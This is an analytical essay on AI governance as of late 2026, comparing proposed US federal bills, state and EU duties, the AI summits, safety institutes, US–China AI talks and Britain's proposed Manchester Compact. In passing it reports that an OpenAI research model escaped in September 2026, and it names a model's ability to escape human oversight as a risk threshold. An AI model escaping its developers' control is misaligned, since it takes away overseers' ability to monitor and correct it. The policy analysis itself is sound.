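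*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's bill relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
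- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This draft by two Democrats and a Republican would place government testers inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm others.

Only the SAFE draft directly addresses the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could also limit the inputs to model development, possibly including computing power, and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

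Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous activity almost at once. Even if Congress passed it at the start of January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors of all three proposals will probably have to start again in the next one.

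Companies are lobbying for weaker rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Which duties are in force

The next table sorts the duties from the lightest to the heaviest. Those in the last column have no legal force yet.

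| Duty | In force, or enacted with a start date | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | California, and New York from 2027 | Similar bills in other states |
| Report incidents | EU and California, and New York from 2027 | Similar bills in other states |
| Assess risk | EU, California and South Korea | Government testing inside companies (SAFE) |
| Use outside evaluators | Illinois from 2027, and signatories of the EU code with some exceptions | Independent checks (FRONTIER and MONITOR) |
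| Obtain approval before release | China, for services to the public | MONITOR |
| Stop selling a model | The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market | Power to block release (all three federal proposals) |
| Slow or stop development | None | Limits on the growth of capabilities (SAFE), and Sanders's ban on superintelligence |

The last row matters most to the pessimists. No law in the table caps training or forbids a company from building a more capable model. The EU act applies in 27 countries and bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but even it is not a binding international limit on AI development.

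### Whether similar laws add up to restraint

Grace argued in 2022 that countries can coordinate without a treaty by separately adopting similar rules. CSIS describes something like this happening with AI. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which American state legislators copied and EU negotiators used as a benchmark. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the European code. Many of the same companies and campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

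These rules spread because legislators copied one another, which also kept the rules weak. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had a law that the industry could accept, legislators in New York and Massachusetts moved their own bills towards it, and New York's bill lost its ban on deploying the riskiest models. If every government copies the mildest law that has passed, their rules will be similar but will restrain very little.

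A pessimist can add that disclosure does not slow development. A company can publish a safety plan and train its next model on the same day, and the plan may not be good. CSIS cites one assessment of companies' risk management in which the best company scored 34%. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argue that transparency will not be enough without binding federal standards (ARI 2026).

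AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with disclosure because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument has some merit, since officials cannot set sensible limits without knowing what the models can do. Incident reports could also give governments early warning of a loss of control. But Phillips-Robins and Singer observe that neither state law specifies how officials should analyse the reports. New York's regulator will not publish its first annual summary until 2028.

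The thresholds are another weakness. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold used in California and New York. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported the concern that such rules could miss smaller, more efficiently trained models. The EU can designate a model that falls below its threshold. Californian legislators considered and then dropped a slower version of this power, which would have required the attorney general to ask their permission. New York's regulator can recommend changes to the law in its 2028 report, but by then better training methods will probably have brought more capable models below the threshold.

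Grace's route is more promising if legislators start copying limits instead of disclosure rules. It would not need dozens of countries, since the United States and China have nearly all the leading developers. If Congress passed something like the SAFE draft and used it to slow every American company, none would have to fear losing to an American rival that kept going. But if the limit outlasted the American lead over Chinese companies, China would have to adopt a similar one, and its current rules do not cap training.

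## Whether summits, safety institutes and US–China talks count as restraint

No country's laws bind its rivals, so governments that want to restrain AI development everywhere have to agree with one another. Since November 2023 they have held four large summits on AI, founded institutes to test models and started talks between Washington and Beijing. As of December 2026 none of this has produced a binding international limit on AI development. Supporters regard it as groundwork for such a limit, while critics suspect that governments are holding meetings instead of setting one.

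### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | What they forbade | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks and support joint research | Nothing | Talk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | To work out when a model's risks would be severe | Nothing | Talk, with voluntary promises by companies |
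| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI inclusive and sustainable | Nothing | Talk |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | To spread AI's benefits and cooperate voluntarily | Nothing | Talk |

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as finding next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". The hosts therefore assumed that development should continue and asked how.

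*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* states that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that people might lose control of them. It was the first time so many governments had jointly acknowledged the problem that MIRI worked on. But the signatories put the responsibility on developers and asked little of them. They "encourage" developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about how they plan to measure and reduce the dangers.

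Some campaigners had wanted far more. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) asked governments to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had already used. The only exception would be one multinational laboratory, which would study how to control advanced AI. Companies training somewhat smaller models would have to show beforehand that the models were safe. MIRI put the same 10^24 cap in its draft treaty two years later.

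Miotti and Wasil also described in advance what would count as success. At an "excellent" summit, governments would commit to concrete limits on scaling (building ever larger models) and to ending the race to AGI. At an "adequate" one, they would recognise the risk of extinction and accept in principle that they must limit scaling. At an "insufficient" one, they would endorse voluntary measures and let scaling continue. Bletchley was insufficient by this standard, although governments agreed on some common principles, which Miotti and Wasil had not expected of a failed summit.

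One reader was more pleased. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reader graded the declaration's wording "maybe B+" because it was slightly better than expected, and hoped that agreements "with teeth" would follow.

At Seoul, ministers took a step towards such an agreement. They said they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and gave a model's ability to escape human oversight as one example. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. Common thresholds would have been useful because countries have to agree on what level is dangerous before they can agree to stop there. China sent a delegation but did not sign. Companies separately made promises at Seoul, including a conditional one to stop development.

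The Paris summit produced no thresholds. The French hosts had changed its name from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit, and much of the discussion was about investment and jobs. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The United States again signed the summit declaration in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could sign despite this position because the declaration was voluntary and required nothing that the administration opposed. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

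The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the texts covered catastrophe less and less. Wider membership has some value because any country with enough chips might one day defect, but the United States and China had already signed at Bletchley.

### What safety institutes can do

The Bletchley summit's most lasting result was a new kind of government office, the AI safety institute. Britain announced its institute at the summit, and the United States announced one the same week. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists the British institute's functions as testing advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing information with other countries and organisations.

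Staff at the institutes might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or get around the model's own safeguards. They send the results to the developer, who can fix any problems before release. But neither institute has a legal right to demand access to a model or to stop a company from training or releasing one, and both learn about unreleased models mainly from the companies that build them.

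At Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and several leading companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement had no legal force and did not include China. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the British institute access to their models before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

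In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network with ten members, again without China. The members compare their methods and run joint tests, so two countries testing the same model are more likely to reach the same result. One member, the EU's AI Office, also enforces the EU's AI Act and has legal powers the others lack. The network itself belongs on the ladder's second step, shared information.

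The British and American institutes, the first two founded, both soon dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. It stopped working on bias and free speech to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

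The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for dangerous abilities, but it also has to assess foreign AI and protect American companies from foreign rules that the government considers burdensome. Its report on DeepSeek that autumn found the Chinese models less capable and less secure than American ones. Because its job includes helping the American side compete, the center would find it hard to act as a neutral inspector. In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

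The safety institutes' new names matter less than their powers, which have hardly changed. The draft SAFE legislation in Congress would make the American office a means of restraint, but it is not law.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks, but the Assembly told them not to prescribe policies and left military AI out of their mandate. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

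The Security Council could do more than any other UN body because its resolutions can bind every member state. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it on the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026 (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so the Council could quickly make an agreement between them binding on everyone else, but it could not impose a rule on either of them.

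One international agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, is a treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council members.

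Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and consider whether to ban particular uses. This could help someone who was wrongly denied government benefits because of an algorithm.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is legally binding, but it would do very little to restrain AGI. It does not cover national defence, and countries can exempt whatever they do to protect national security. It also mostly leaves out research and development on systems not yet in use, the stage that pessimists fear most. Each country may choose whether to apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or take other measures. China has not signed.

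### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were discussing AI before 2026. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under President Trump. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a first dialogue on AI just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

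After the visit, both governments published the same two results on AI: a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US government calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term. But China's official list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The AI talks are seventh of the eight items on that list.

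Neither text specifies when a government would have to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. For example, OpenAI's research model escaped that same month, and it is impossible to tell from the published terms whether American officials would have to report such an escape to China.

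Governments might not want to use a channel for warning each other about escaped models, because a warning also reveals that the model exists, roughly what it can do and how badly its owner guards it. The same conflict between openness and security makes arms inspections difficult. A government is most likely to send a warning when it needs the other side's help, or when the other side would find out anyway.

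The channel would also be only part of an emergency system. Miotti and Wasil proposed one with a way to detect danger, an alarm that quickly reaches the right officials, and the power to halt training or withdraw a model. They wanted governments to practise using it and time how long a halt took. The US–China channel could serve as the alarm, but someone would still have to detect the danger and have the authority to stop it.

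Even so, the agreement is further evidence against Yudkowsky's view that rival powers could no longer set up a direct line, and this line is specifically for AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. These positions are compatible, since two countries can make a deal without accepting global rules. Such a deal may even be more useful than global rules, as long as nearly all the leading developers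 are in those two countries.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result the day after the meeting, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a Voice of America report from the same month, found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

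If Bessent's account is right, this is a voluntary promise, the third step on the ladder, and it does forbid something. It is also broader than the promise made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it while racing to build AGI, and it would not stop an unaligned superintelligence from acting without human orders.

Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with competition, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This probably explains why the two leaders could agree so easily. Few governments want a machine to start a war without their approval, so each was giving up something it did not want. A limit on AI development would be a large sacrifice for both. In the same interview, Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese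 models, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules that week.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would use the position to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

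Burnham made the plan more urgent on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. The day before, the AI Security Institute had told him in a letter that companies were already using AI to build new models. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the letter as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always behaves as its developers intend. By one of its figures, the research agents that OpenAI used in September were worth about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares.

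Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Openness:** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
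- **Benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails would extend to more countries duties that some national laws already impose. The first could be much stricter. Burnham's own institute told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model does what its developers intend. If that is right, a country that took the first guardrail literally would have to stop companies from training more powerful models until someone found out how. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. He proposes no cap or ban, and does not say what should happen to a model that fails to meet the standard.

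The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States and China both belong to it. But it makes decisions by consensus, its declarations are not legally binding, and either country could refuse to sign. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, less than two weeks before Burnham's appeal, suggest that the United States would object to anything resembling global regulation.

### Why the meetings might lead to limits

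International limits have often followed earlier agreements that set none. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, countries promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer and exchange information, but not to make fewer of the chemicals that damaged it. Two and a half years later, many of them signed the Montreal Protocol, which did cut production. The earlier convention gave them a legal framework and a circle of officials who knew one another.

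Nuclear arms control also began with modest steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, banned most nuclear tests that August and first capped their long-range missiles in 1972. If a cap on AI followed the incident channel by the same nine years, it would arrive in 2035, about three years after the median MIRI researcher expected AGI. If it took only two months, as the test ban did, governments would already have acted.

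The new bodies also supply things that a treaty would need. At Bletchley, governments backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, according to a statement in UK parliamentary records, and it became the *International AI Safety Report*. Negotiators who wanted a cap that fell over time would need an agreed estimate of how quickly training methods improve, and the report offers one. The institutes, a kind of office no government had before 2023, employ people who can measure whether a model has reached a danger level.

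Safety institutes without legal powers can still influence governments. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a Saturday, received the institute's letter on the Sunday and called for an international agreement on the Monday. He had already wanted a deal since September, but the letter gave him a warning from his own experts that he could publish.

Shared science could also raise governments' estimates of the danger, and regular contact could make rivals less suspicious of each other. Both changes would make holding back more attractive in Grace's game. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that competition makes it very difficult for the US and China "to take aggressive action together". Other analysts ABC interviewed thought modest steps could still lead to closer diplomacy.

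### Why they might take the place of limits

Climate diplomacy is a less encouraging precedent. Countries signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and have met almost every year since 1995, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1992. Countries have agreed on targets and reporting, and emissions would probably be higher without these agreements, but each government still decides how much to cut.

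AI development has not visibly slowed since the summits began, either. Vladimir Nesov estimates that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will use about 75 times as many training operations as GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the Bletchley summit. Export controls and electricity shortages have probably slowed developers more than any summit declaration has.

Summits and declarations can do harm if they reduce the pressure for stronger measures. A leader who has signed a declaration can tell worried voters that the government is acting, and officials who spend a year preparing a summit have less time to prepare a law. The Asilomar conference may have reduced the pressure for regulation in the same way.

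Britain is the best example so far of a government putting international agreement before domestic regulation. In 2024 the Labour Party, which Burnham now leads, promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Britain still has no such law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament. One reasonable argument for this order is that a British law could not restrain American or Chinese developers. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could regulate one leading developer without waiting for other countries.

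The argument that talks replace limits is weaker for the United States. Talks can only replace a limit that the government would otherwise have set, and the Trump administration opposed AI regulation before it started talking to China. Without the incident channel, it most likely still would have set no limit. The argument is also weaker for many countries at the summits, which have no leading developers to restrain.

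Miotti and Wasil's complaint about Bletchley was more limited and holds up better. They feared that governments would let companies keep scaling until some unspecified later date, when AI would be much closer to causing disaster. Three years later, no government has proposed a date or capability level at which all countries would stop scaling.

### How to tell which is happening

The existence of talks is weak evidence either way about restraint, because governments that meant to negotiate a cap would start by talking, and so would governments that only wanted to seem busy. Better evidence would be an action that only one of these two kinds of government would take.

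| Evidence | Expected from a first step | Expected from a substitute | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive declarations | They become more specific | They become vaguer as more countries sign | Vaguer from Seoul to New Delhi |
| Earlier promises | Later meetings fulfil them | Governments let them lapse | Paris produced no risk thresholds |
| National laws | Governments legislate while they negotiate | Governments cite the talks as a reason to wait | The EU has legislated, and Britain is waiting |
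| Safety institutes | They gain the right to demand access or order a halt | They continue to depend on companies' goodwill | Mostly dependent, with new powers proposed in Congress |
| US–China incident channel | Each side reports its own embarrassing incidents | The sides use it only for complaints, or not at all | Too new to judge |
| Cost | Governments give up something they want | They promise what they would have done anyway | No government has given up AI development |

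On this evidence, the summits look more like a substitute for restraint. The best chance to make them more than that came when ministers at Seoul promised to define severe risks, but governments did not take it. The US–China talks are harder to judge because they are only a few months old and went from a first dialogue to an agreed incident channel within weeks.

The last row is the most informative, since a promise that requires sacrifice is hard to fake. A cap would be one example. The United States could also give Chinese experts advance notice of its largest training runs, or China could let foreign inspectors count the chips in one data centre. Either disclosure would give a rival valuable information and test whether the rival did the same. An agreement on which AI abilities should trigger a pause would also be significant, even without a date, because a government that later ignored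 it would have to explain why.

Some of this evidence may arrive by mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. The AI Security Institute plans to publish its proposed international standards before then. The standards would give the Manchester Compact the beginnings of a limit if they specify a test that a model must pass before its developer may train a more capable one. Governments could adopt standards that cover only disclosure without delaying any training runs.
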